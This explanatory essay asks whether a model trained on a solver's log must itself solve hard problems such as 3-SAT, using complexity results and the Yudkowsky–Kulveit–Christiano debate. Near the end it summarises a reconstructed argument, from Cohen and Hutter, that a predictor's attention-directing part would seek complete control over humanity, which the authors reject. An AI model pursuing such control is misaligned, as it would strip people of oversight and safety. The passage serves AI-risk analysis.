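# Does imitating a solver's answers require solving the problem? Worst-case and average-case hardness for learned predictors

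## Solvers, predictors and what "hard" means

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources any program needs to solve a given problem. Machine learning builds programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Both fields apply when one program solves problems and a second learns from a log of its answers to predict what the first would print.

People often argue that the learner can succeed only if it can also solve the problems, and that it must then do a comparable amount of computation. This argument is persuasive because complexity theorists have strong grounds for thinking that some problems have no fast solution. They call such problems "hard", using the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

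### A solver and its log

The running example is a program for a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT, meaning one concrete question, is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. It consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of three variables, or negations of variables, joined by "or". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true entry. The program, or solver, receives a formula and prints a satisfying assignment, or "none" if there isn't one.

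Here is an instance with three variables and five clauses, where ¬ means "not":

(a or b or c) and (a or b or ¬c) and (a or ¬b or c) and (¬a or b or ¬c) and (¬a or ¬b or ¬c)

Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. Each can be written as three digits for the values of a, b and c in that order, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, so it rules out 000. In the same way, the other four clauses rule out 001, 010, 101 and 111. The remaining three assignments, 011, 100 and 110, satisfy all five clauses.

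A solver need not check all eight assignments. A simple one takes the variables in order, tries 0 (false) before 1 (true), and backs up when it hits a contradiction. On this formula it sets a to 0, which shrinks the first two clauses to (b or c) and (b or ¬c). It then sets b to 0, but c would have to be both true and false, so it backs up and sets b to 1. The clause (a or ¬b or c) now forces c to be 1, the last two clauses hold because a is 0, and the solver prints 011. The other two satisfying assignments are equally correct, and the solver prints 011 only because of the order in which it tries variables and values.

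Suppose the program's owner keeps a log, and each run adds one line to it:

`a b c / a b -c / a -b c / -a b -c / -a -b -c => 0 1 1`

A line like this is a solver record, which is an instance followed by the solver's answer. A fuller log might also include the trace, the intermediate steps such as the dead end at b = 0. After some months the log holds millions of lines, and somebody trains a predictor on it. The predictor is a learned model that reads the formula and gives probabilities for the characters after the arrow.

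With three variables the task is trivial, since a lookup table would do. The argument about imitation concerns what happens as the formulas grow.

### Polynomial time, and the gap between checking and finding

Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments. Ten variables have 1,024. A hundred have about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion assignments a second would need about forty trillion years to try them all. A method whose number of steps is the cube of the number of variables would take 1,000 steps for ten variables, about the same as exhaustive search, but only a million for a hundred.

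Complexity theorists mainly distinguish between these two kinds of growth. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, and complexity theorists call such an algorithm efficient. This distinction is crude, because a running time of n^100 counts as efficient even though it is impractical for all but the smallest inputs.

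Most of the theory concerns decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. The solver in the example handles the matching search problem, which is to print such an assignment. For 3-SAT the difference matters little, because anyone with a program for the decision problem can use it to search. The program first reports that the formula above is satisfiable, and then that it is still satisfiable with a fixed at 0, so a stays at 0. Fixing b at 0 as well makes the formula unsatisfiable, so b must be 1. With those values kept, fixing c at 0 also makes it unsatisfiable, so c must be 1. These four questions produce 011, and a formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions. An efficient way to decide would therefore give an efficient way to search. If deciding is hard, then printing assignments is hard too.

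P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm always answers correctly. NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which the algorithm checks by plugging in the values and confirming that every clause holds. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

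A third class, coNP, contains the decision problems whose "no" answers have short checkable certificates. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs there, because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. No one has found a kind of proof for yes answers that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. If we add the clauses (a or ¬b or ¬c), (¬a or b or c) and (¬a or ¬b or c) to the example, all eight assignments fail. The obvious proof is a list of the eight failures, but such a list doubles in length with every new variable.

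Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with the same asymmetry. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check that length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. By June 2003 researchers had ruled out every tour below 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69 units, and they closed it in May 2004. A program that looks for the shortest tour is an optimizer, a solver that searches for the best-scoring answer. The decision version, "is there a tour within this limit?", is in NP, and a tour within the limit proves that the answer is yes. If the limit is one unit below the best tour anyone has found, failing to find a shorter tour does not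 prove that the answer is no.

### Reductions and NP-hardness

Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction efficiently translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same yes-or-no answer.

Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match is a good case to try by hand. Each region gets three variables: "this region is red", "this region is green" and "this region is blue". One clause per region joins these with "or", which requires the region to have a colour. For each border and each colour, another clause forbids both neighbours from having that colour. For France, Spain and red, that clause is (¬"France is red" or ¬"Spain is red"), with one entry repeated to make three. The resulting formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the map has a colouring. If the assignment allows a region two colours, either can be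 used.

Anyone with a 3-SAT solver can therefore also colour maps, so 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring, up to the polynomial cost of translating. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed more generally that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. 3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and the decision version of the tour problem is another. An efficient algorithm for either one would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

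NP-hardness is a conditional kind of hardness. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would imply that P = NP, but nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons to doubt that one exists. Many people have looked for an efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and finding one would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. The post treats the second reason as more compelling, though still not a proof.

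The record of failed attempts now looks less impressive. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. It had stood for 27 years when OpenAI announced a disproof in October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anthropic followed with its own paper. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

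The new algorithm's running time is a polynomial in the size of the formula, multiplied by 2 to a power that grows like n · log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, that power drops below any fixed multiple of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. The running time still outgrows every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The saving also appears only at very large n. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the unspecified constant in the exponent, the factor multiplying n is 1 at 65,536 variables and still three quarters at 2 to the 64th power (about 18 billion billion) variables.

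Opinion on whether P ≠ NP has barely moved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the refutation, then raised it by a point when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The imitation argument can therefore still safely rely on the claim that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, assuming P ≠ NP, but no longer on the claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

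### Hard on every instance, or hard on some?

A problem can be NP-hard even if people can solve some large instances of it. The tour problem is NP-hard, for example, but people solved the Swedish tour, which has 24,978 stops. As Eurasia Review observes, solving one enormous instance is a different achievement from solving the general problem. Similarly, working satisfiability programs often solve large formulas quickly but take exponential time on others.

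When a complexity theorist calls 3-SAT hard, the claim is one of worst-case hardness: no efficient algorithm is right on every instance. Spelled out, this means that for each efficient algorithm there are formulas on which it goes wrong. There must be infinitely many of them, since a programmer could patch a finite number of failures with a table of corrections. But the claim contains no information about where the failures lie, and for all it guarantees, they could be a vanishing share of the formulas of each size. (Average-case hardness, a different and stronger property, concerns the instances that a stated distribution typically produces.)

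The claim is also about how difficulty grows with input size. It places no limit on what a program can do with formulas of up to 200 variables, for example, because a finite but enormous table could hold all the answers. Conversely, Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P = NP might not yield an algorithm fast enough to use.

### How a predictor learns from the log

The predictor trains on the solver's log, which is a sample from a distribution over records. That distribution depends on which formulas reach the solver and how often. If a university timetabling office owns the solver, most of the formulas will concern rooms and hours, and they will be similar from term to term.

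The predictor is typically a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks such as words, parts of words or single characters. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, a task called next-token prediction. If each digit of the answer in the logged example counts as one token, the probability of the whole answer is the probability of 0 given the formula, times the probability of 1 given the formula and that 0, times the probability of the final 1 given everything before it.

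The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, one half gives 1 bit, and 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits.

Suppose that on the example formula the predictor gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 and the third 0.9. The losses are 1, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, which total 1.47 bits. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36 for the complete answer, and the negative logarithm of 0.36 is also 1.47, so scoring the answer digit by digit or all at once gives the same loss. A predictor that ignored the formula and gave each digit even odds would have a loss of 3 bits, while one that had fully learned the solver's habits would have a loss close to zero.

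Training makes many small adjustments to the network's numbers, each of which tends to lower the average loss over a batch of records. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the characters in the log, and no step checks whether an assignment satisfies a formula. Each formula counts in proportion to how often it appears, so one that appears once in a million lines contributes about a millionth of the weight in the average. A predictor can therefore reach a low average loss and still do badly on formulas that the timetabling office almost never sends. A predictor's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest average loss achievable with unlimited computation.

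A hardness theorem is about solving every formula, of every size, exactly, whereas training only requires a low average loss on whatever records are available. This raises the question of how much of the theorem applies to a predictor that does well in training.

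## The argument, premise by premise

The argument about imitation starts from a solver's log and ends with a claim about what goes on inside the predictor. With Q standing for the problem that the solver works on, it runs as follows:

1. The solver's answers settle instances of Q.
2. Q is hard.
3. A predictor with a low loss on the solver's records gives those answers.
4. So the predictor solves Q, and needs about as much computation as the solver.
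5. So the predictor contains something like an optimizer.

Lines 4 and 5 are conclusions, but each needs an assumption that the earlier lines don't supply. Any of the five lines can fail, so all five count as premises here.

### Where each premise could fail

Whether Premise 1 holds depends on what Q is. A satisfying assignment proves that its formula is satisfiable, but the 3-SAT program gives no proof when it prints "none", so that answer is reliable only if the program has no bugs and never stops its search early. Likewise, the tour of Sweden that Helsgaun's optimizer found did not itself show that no shorter tour existed. A log of such tours contains answers to "what is a good tour?", which may be much easier than "what is the best tour?". For 3-SAT, Q could also mean printing any satisfying assignment, or printing the one that this particular program prints.

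Premise 2 also depends on what Q is. If Q means all 3-SAT formulas, it is hard in the worst case, but the log covers only a small part of it. If Q means the formulas a timetabling office sends, the log covers it well, but NP-hardness gives no reason to think those formulas are hard. The argument needs one meaning of Q that makes premises 1 and 2 both true.

Premise 3 is the step from a low loss to exact answers. Suppose each answer is 100 binary digits long and the predictor gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99. Its loss is only about 0.0145 bits per digit, against 1 bit for blind guessing. But the probability of sampling the solver's exact answer is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, and a single wrong digit can leave a clause unsatisfied.

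Premise 4 is about how much computation is needed. A proof that Q is hard would give a lower bound on the running time of every program that solves Q, but the solver itself may take far longer than that bound. A simple backtracking program repeats work that a better one avoids, so a predictor might match its answers in far fewer steps. The hardness of Q can also imply that a network won't reach a low loss on it, since a network does a limited amount of work for each token and Q may need more than that.

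Premise 5 moves from the amount of computation to the kind. A program could take as many steps as an optimizer without comparing any candidate answers, so a large amount of computation doesn't by itself show that a program is searching.

### Yudkowsky's lists of primes and hashes

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave this line of thought its standard examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who thought that a language model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models, which learn by next-token prediction.)

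One premise is that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A line might read 8633, 89, 97. Whoever compiled the list picked two primes and multiplied them, but the predictor sees the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to give 89 a high probability. It can then get 97 by division. Factoring 8633 is easy, but no published method can factor the product when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

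His other list pairs the hash of a text with the text itself. A hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string. It is quick to compute, but there is no known practical way to recover the text from the hash. Anyone can produce such a list by choosing texts and hashing them, but a predictor that sees the hash first would have to break the hash function to predict the text. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need more intelligence than whoever produced the text.

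He extends the point to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment came out. People spend hours writing passages that a model has to predict as it goes, using only as many serial steps as it has layers, perhaps 200. Predicting which mistake a person will make can also take more skill than making it.

All of this concerns how hard the task becomes as the loss approaches its lowest possible value. Yudkowsky does not claim that models get there. He calls it obvious that GPT won't succeed with primes of significant size. When he imagines a mind that could give a 20 per cent probability to the next nonsense word somebody makes up, he adds that he isn't placing GPTs at that level. His post supports the claim that if a predictor had a near-perfect loss on those lists, it would be able to factor large numbers and invert hashes, but it gives no reason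 to expect such a predictor.

The lists also differ from a solver's log. The compiler of the prime list did the easy half of the work and left the hard half to the reader, while a solver does the hard half itself. A predictor that had learned the solver's program could run it, so apart from any random choices the solver makes, predicting the log need take no more computation than producing it. Yudkowsky's examples show that prediction can take more computation than production, but premise 4 requires that it can't take much less.

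### The exchange under the post

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a reply to Yudkowsky in which he agreed that nothing caps a text predictor at human level, but rejected the reasoning. He argued that brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, and that with unlimited resources this task is as general and as hard as predicting text. In his view, people and GPTs differ in the data they receive, their architecture and the limits on their resources. Both face a problem he called "cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error. A bounded mind would put little effort into predicting strings that follow the words "this is a list of random numbers", especially if inferring the process behind them seemed to require a lot of computation.

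Kulveit's point weakens premise 3. If only rare formulas need a long search, a network that learned to search would use capacity on a tiny part of its score, and it could usually lower its loss more by improving elsewhere. But another remark in his reply helps the argument. He wrote that people make both systematic and random errors, and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. A solver that always tries 0 before 1 has similarly systematic habits, so running a copy of it may be the most efficient way to predict its answers, at least on small formulas.

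Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit objected that nobody can compare the difficulty of two tasks without saying how well each must be done. He argued that humans would fail at predicting text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at functioning as a human, so neither task ranks above the other. Yudkowsky then explained that he was rebutting the view that imitating human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. He was not claiming that perfect text prediction is harder in principle than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved to solve, a claim he called "just false". Kulveit accepted the rebuttal but still objected to the steps leading up to it.

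His demand for a performance threshold also applies to premise 4. Predicting a solver's answers with zero excess loss might take an enormous amount of computation, while predicting them with an excess loss of five bits per answer might take very little.

In the LessWrong comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader worked out what training would do with the hash list. A model could easily produce realistic lines by privately picking a text, hashing it, and printing the hash followed by the text. But if hashes use 64 symbols, the first symbol of the model's hash would match the real line only about once in 64 times. If the model gave each of the other symbols a probability of one in a billion, it would lose about 30 bits on nearly every line. It would lose only 6 bits each time if it spread its probability evenly over the 64 symbols, so training favours the even spread. The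 trained model then prints a meaningless hash followed by unrelated text. Another commenter offered a million dollars for a proof of P ≠ NP within five minutes, to suggest that an incentive doesn't make anyone smarter.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, used a game to make a similar point on the EA Forum, where the post also appeared. In his version of rock paper scissors, players see the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time without breaking any encryption. Guessing evenly among the three moves gives a log loss of 1.58 bits. Unlimited computation could bring that loss to zero, but the difficulty of doing so is irrelevant to a predictor whose loss stays at 1.58 bits.

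Christiano's main objection was to premise 5. He wrote that the loss function alone does not determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. For example, a model asked how a news story will turn out could forecast the outcome directly, or it could predict a person's reasoning about the story step by step and use the resulting conclusion. If the step-by-step method works better, part of the model's ability comes from useful steps it copied from people.

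If a solver's log includes traces, the predictor can take the same two approaches. It could work out 011 before printing the first digit, or it could print the solver's steps (a = 0, b = 0, contradiction, b = 1, c = 1), each of which requires simplifying only a few clauses. In the second case, the search happens in the printed text, so the network doesn't need to search internally first. Christiano expected that in the limit a model would have almost no use for the copied steps, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so the question is empirical.

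On the EA Forum, a commenter called titotal imagined a GPT trained only on human chess games. Predicting the moves of a champion like Magnus Carlsen would take a brilliant understanding of chess, titotal argued, but the chess program Stockfish would still easily beat the model because it had learned human chess. Tom Shlomi replied that the result depends on the order of information in each record. If the records name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when told that white wins. If records listed the outputs of logical circuits before their inputs, a good enough predictor would be an NP-oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. (Finding an input that makes a circuit output "true" is closely related to 3-SAT.) Shlomi thought that GPT-9 would almost certainly not become an NP-oracle, because of the limits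 of training and architecture. He also agreed that when a record follows the order of the computation, as the solver's log does, a predictor won't outperform the process it imitates.

### Later versions, and the optimizer inside

One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* judged that the debate had become academic by 2024, because developers had begun to supplement human text with synthetic data and other training techniques. That criticism doesn't affect the argument about solvers, since a solver's log is synthetic data. Another commenter defended the post as a claim about incentives, namely that a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by improving. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much training will improve the model.

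*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, repeats the claim about difficulty and illustrates it with doctors who write case histories. A predictor that has read only the first half of a case history has to work out how the case ended, which the doctor already knew when writing it.

Premise 5 requires more than a difficult task. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list many things a capable language model could be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that minimises its own loss. They mostly assume it is a predictive model of the world. They also discuss a case similar to the solver's log, in which the model predicts another AI system's output, and consider it highly unsafe because that system may be unsafe. But they don't assume the predictor gains all of its target's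 abilities. In their example, a human-level AI that mimics a superintelligence remains at human level, just as a human mimic would. They also expect a model to simulate distant parts of the world only coarsely, because finer simulation brings diminishing returns in accuracy.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that brains get their competent behaviour from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, while today's language models get theirs largely from imitation. If he is right, a model could reproduce a reward-trained teacher's good moves without being trained on the teacher's reward. Byrnes is not optimistic about AI, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he attributes his extra concern to future superintelligent systems, which he expects to differ systematically from today's language models.

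Calling a system a predictor doesn't rule out that it is also an optimizer. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander calls the emphasis on next-token prediction a confusion of levels. He argues that people, who plan and search, are predictors of the next sense-datum on the same level that an AI is a next-token predictor.

Yudkowsky's own conclusion fits badly with premise 5. He thinks that because predicting text is a different and harder task than being human, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans. He says that someone who predicts how to chip a flint handaxe is not mostly a process that behaves like a handaxe. By the same reasoning, a system that predicts an optimizer need not work like one.

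Another argument for an internal optimizer doesn't depend on the solver's problem. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct it from a 2008 text by Yudkowsky. In their reconstruction, very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention, and these decisions must serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining complete control over humanity, so the part of the model that directs attention will recognise this and try to gain that control.

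Cohen and Hutter reject the steps about control. So far, this part's choices have visibly affected only the computation leading up to each prediction. An account of its situation limited to that computation fits everything the part has observed and is simpler than one that follows the effects of its choices into the physical world. The part is therefore unlikely to give the more complex account much weight.

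They do not dispute that a strong predictor might contain a goal-directed part. But that part's goal would be to predict accurately, whereas a tour optimizer's goal is to find a short tour. A network could search for accurate predictions without having any procedure for finding short tours, and the hardness of the tour problem is evidence only about that procedure.

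## What counts as a match: any valid answer, the solver's own answer, or a near miss

A predictor can match a solver in at least four senses. It could output any valid answer, such as any assignment that satisfies a given formula, or it could output the solver's own answer. It could also output an answer of nearly equal quality, such as an assignment that satisfies almost every clause or a tour slightly longer than the shortest one. Finally, it could output an answer that agrees with a correct one in most of its symbols, regardless of how good the output is as a solution.

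The five-clause formula in the solver's log is enough to distinguish these targets. Three assignments satisfy it (011, 100 and 110), and the solver prints 011.

| Printed answer | Satisfies the formula? | Solver's own answer? | Clauses satisfied | Digits shared with 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | yes | yes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| 110 | yes | no | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 100 | yes | no | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
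| 010 | no | no | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

A predictor that printed 100 would satisfy the formula but match no digits of the log. One that printed 010 would match two of the three digits but leave the clause (a or ¬b or c) unsatisfied.

Training targets the solver's own answer, although log loss also rewards getting only some of its digits right. Saying that a predictor "solves the problem" means that it gives valid answers. If the solver is correct, a predictor that always reproduces its answers also meets the other three targets, but meeting any of those doesn't guarantee a match with the solver.

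Theorists have proved worst-case hardness results for all four targets, assuming P ≠ NP or a similar assumption. None of these results rules out an algorithm that fails only on contrived formulas that nobody would send to a solver.

### When the solver's own answer is harder than the problem

A small change to the formulas makes a valid answer trivial and the solver's answer hard. Take any 3-SAT formula and add a new variable z as an extra entry in every clause. Anyone can satisfy the new formula by setting z to 1. But suppose z comes first in the solver's order. The solver tries z = 0, which gives back the original formula, and moves on to z = 1 only if the original has no satisfying assignment. The first digit it prints is therefore 0 if the original formula is satisfiable and 1 if it isn't, so predicting that one digit on every such formula is NP-hard. (The clauses now have four entries,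 but a standard trick splits each of them into two clauses of three, using another new variable that goes at the end of the order.)

The method that finds an assignment with n + 1 yes-or-no questions also tries 0 before 1, so it finds the same assignment as this solver. An efficient way to decide satisfiability would therefore be enough to predict this solver exactly.

Other solvers have answers that are harder still, and describing their difficulty requires a larger class than NP. PSPACE is the class of decision problems that some algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computation can run for a very long time in a small memory. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits goes through about 1.3 × 10^30 values before it repeats. PSPACE contains NP, because a program can try every possible certificate in turn and erase each one before writing the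 next. Theorists strongly believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, so an efficient algorithm for one would imply P = PSPACE and therefore P = NP.

The clearest example of a solver whose answers are this hard comes from linear programming, the problem of maximising a quantity such as profit under linear limits. Suppose a bakery earns 2 on each cake and 1 on each loaf. A cake takes 2 units of flour and a loaf takes 1. The bakery has 10 units of flour and can bake at most 4 cakes and 6 loaves. The highest possible profit is 10. Baking 4 cakes and 2 loaves earns this, and so does baking 2 cakes and 6 loaves.

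On a graph, the plans that respect all the limits form a polygon, and both of these plans are corners. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the late 1940s, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit. A pivot rule determines which neighbour comes next. Dantzig's own rule increases whichever quantity adds the most profit per unit. Starting with no cakes or loaves, it raises cakes to 4 and then loaves to 2. A rule that began with loaves would end at 2 cakes and 6 loaves. Both answers are optimal, but the two rules would produce different logs.

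Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming is in P, and Karmarkar later found a polynomial-time algorithm that also works well in practice. The simplex method is usually fast, but Klee and Minty showed that with Dantzig's pivot rule it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014), in *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, proved that for some pivot rules, deciding whether the simplex method's route will include a given corner is PSPACE-complete. Their proof uses the Klee-Minty cube, a slightly distorted cube in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a string of binary digits, each move flips one digit, and one route visits every corner with the objective rising at each step. Half of the digits serve as a counter and the other half as the memory of a small computer. At each corner, the rule computes which memory digit the computer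 would flip next and flips it if that raises the objective. Otherwise, the rule advances the counter by one flip, after which the memory flip raises the objective. The route therefore passes through a chosen corner only if the computer reaches a chosen state.

The pivot rule in this proof performs the computation itself, and its inventors call it fairly unnatural. They conjectured that the same result holds for most known rules, but expected this to be difficult to prove.

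*The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Fearnley and Savani, 2014) proves that both the route the simplex method takes under Dantzig's rule and its final answer are hard to predict. The basis is the set of variables that the method allows to be non-zero at a corner. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given variable is in the basis of the optimal solution that the method finds from a given start, however the rule breaks ties.

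Their proof builds a computer's program into the linear program, so that the simplex method runs it. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, and a fixed function F, computable by a small circuit, maps each state to the next. After 2^n steps, the computer must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. Any problem in PSPACE can therefore be written as the task of applying F to a starting state 2^n times and reporting one bit of the result.

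Fearnley and Savani encode this question in a Markov decision process, a model in which each state offers several actions with known rewards and probabilities of leading to other states. A policy fixes one action for each state. An algorithm can improve a policy by switching one action at a time, always making the switch with the largest immediate advantage. In their construction, each switch matches one step of Dantzig's rule on a corresponding linear program. The process contains a clock and two copies of the circuit for F. While the first circuit computes F, the second copies the result into its own inputs, and the circuits swap roles at each tick. The clock ticks 2^n − 1 times, which is enough to apply F 2^n times. A final component makes the optimal policy depend on the digit in question.

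An efficient algorithm can thus find an optimal plan for every bakery, but if P ≠ PSPACE, no efficient algorithm can always determine which optimal plan Dantzig's rule would reach. Fearnley and Savani also repeat Disser and Skutella's observation that people usually take an exponential-time example as a sign that an algorithm is stupid, while a PSPACE-hardness result suggests that it is in some sense clever.

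The hardness result for final answers applies only to linear programs with tied optimal solutions. If there is only one optimal solution, any polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming finds the same answer as Dantzig's rule. Fearnley and Savani acknowledge that a tiny change to the numbers might remove the ties. In the bakery example, raising the profit on a cake from 2 to 2.01 leaves 4 cakes and 2 loaves as the only optimum. Predicting the solver's path, such as whether a given variable ever enters the basis, stays hard without ties, but this matters only if the log records traces and not just final answers.

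A long route isn't always hard to predict, either. Adler and colleagues show this for another of Dantzig's rules, the shadow vertex rule, which also takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. The rule starts from a linear program whose answer is known and gradually changes it into the real one, passing through the corners that are optimal along the way. A predictor can test whether a corner lies on the route by checking whether it is optimal at some point of the change, which takes a few inequalities in one unknown. Premise 4 is that a predictor needs about as much computation as the solver, but it can need far less for questions about this rule's route.

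The hard cases would also be missing from any real log. If the simulated computer has 60 bits of memory, the clock ticks about 1.15 × 10^18 times, which takes more than 36 years at a billion ticks a second.

### Local search and equilibria

Many optimizers use local search, which starts with a candidate answer and makes small improvements until none is left. For tours, a common version called 2-Opt removes two legs and reconnects the pieces the other way if that shortens the tour. It stops at a local optimum, a tour that no single swap of this kind can shorten.

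A program can easily check that a tour is a local optimum by trying every swap, but it is harder to check that the algorithm would have stopped at that particular optimum. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problems* (2023) calls this the standard algorithm problem and reports that it is PSPACE-complete for many kinds of local search. Researchers usually extend the result to a new problem with a "tight" reduction, which ensures that the translated instance has no shortcuts that the original search lacked.

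According to *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (2023), Fischer and Torenvliet proved a slightly stronger result for tours with arbitrary distances. Finding any 2-Opt local optimum reachable from a given starting tour is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. A predictor free to choose among the possible improvements at every step would still face this difficulty.

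Roughgarden and Wang, in *The Complexity of the k-means Method*, proved a similar result for k-means, one of the most common ways to sort data points into groups. The method assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It can implicitly solve PSPACE-complete problems, even though it is extremely fast in practice.

Finding some valid answer can be much easier than following the solver, as with linear programming. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) points out that for some problems, more complicated methods such as linear programming find a local optimum efficiently, while standard local search provably needs exponential time.

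The same gap appears in game theory. A Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The Lemke-Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, finds one by following a path from a known starting point. An abstract version of its task uses an enormous graph in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A small program lists the neighbours of any point. One given point has an arrow out but none in, so the line that begins there must end somewhere.

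Finding an end of any line, other than the given starting point, is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have answers that are easy to check. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) credits Papadimitriou with showing that finding the end of the line that begins at that starting point is PSPACE-complete. There may be many other lines, and their ends are also valid answers to the easier question.

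Finding some Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. The Lemke-Howson algorithm finds one, but which one can depend on an initial choice. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved that finding an equilibrium the algorithm could reach is PSPACE-complete, even if it counts as correct whichever initial choice leads to it.

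These results support premise 2 in an unexpected way. If Q means "print what this solver prints", Q can be far harder than the problem the solver was built for. But a predictor could then fail at Q and still give a valid answer to the original problem every time.

### Answers of nearly equal quality

Researchers working on the tour of Sweden spent eleven months closing the final gap of 69 units, which was less than 0.01 per cent of the tour's length. They would not have needed to do this if a near-optimal tour had been good enough.

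For 3-SAT, the natural measure of an answer's quality is the number of clauses it satisfies. Suppose every clause has three different variables, as in the running example, and a coin toss sets each variable. A clause fails only if all three of its entries are false, which happens one time in eight, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. In the example, three of the eight assignments satisfy all five clauses and the other five satisfy four each. The average is 4.375, which is 7/8 of 5.

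A simple procedure guarantees this proportion without randomness. It goes through the variables in order and gives each one the value that leads to the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if coin tosses set the rest. In the example formula, the expected number is 4.25 with a = 0 and 4.5 with a = 1, so the procedure sets a to 1. Both values of b then give 4.5, and it picks 0. Setting c to 0 satisfies all five clauses. The procedure never revises a choice, and its output, 100, is a valid answer that differs from the solver's 011 in every digit.

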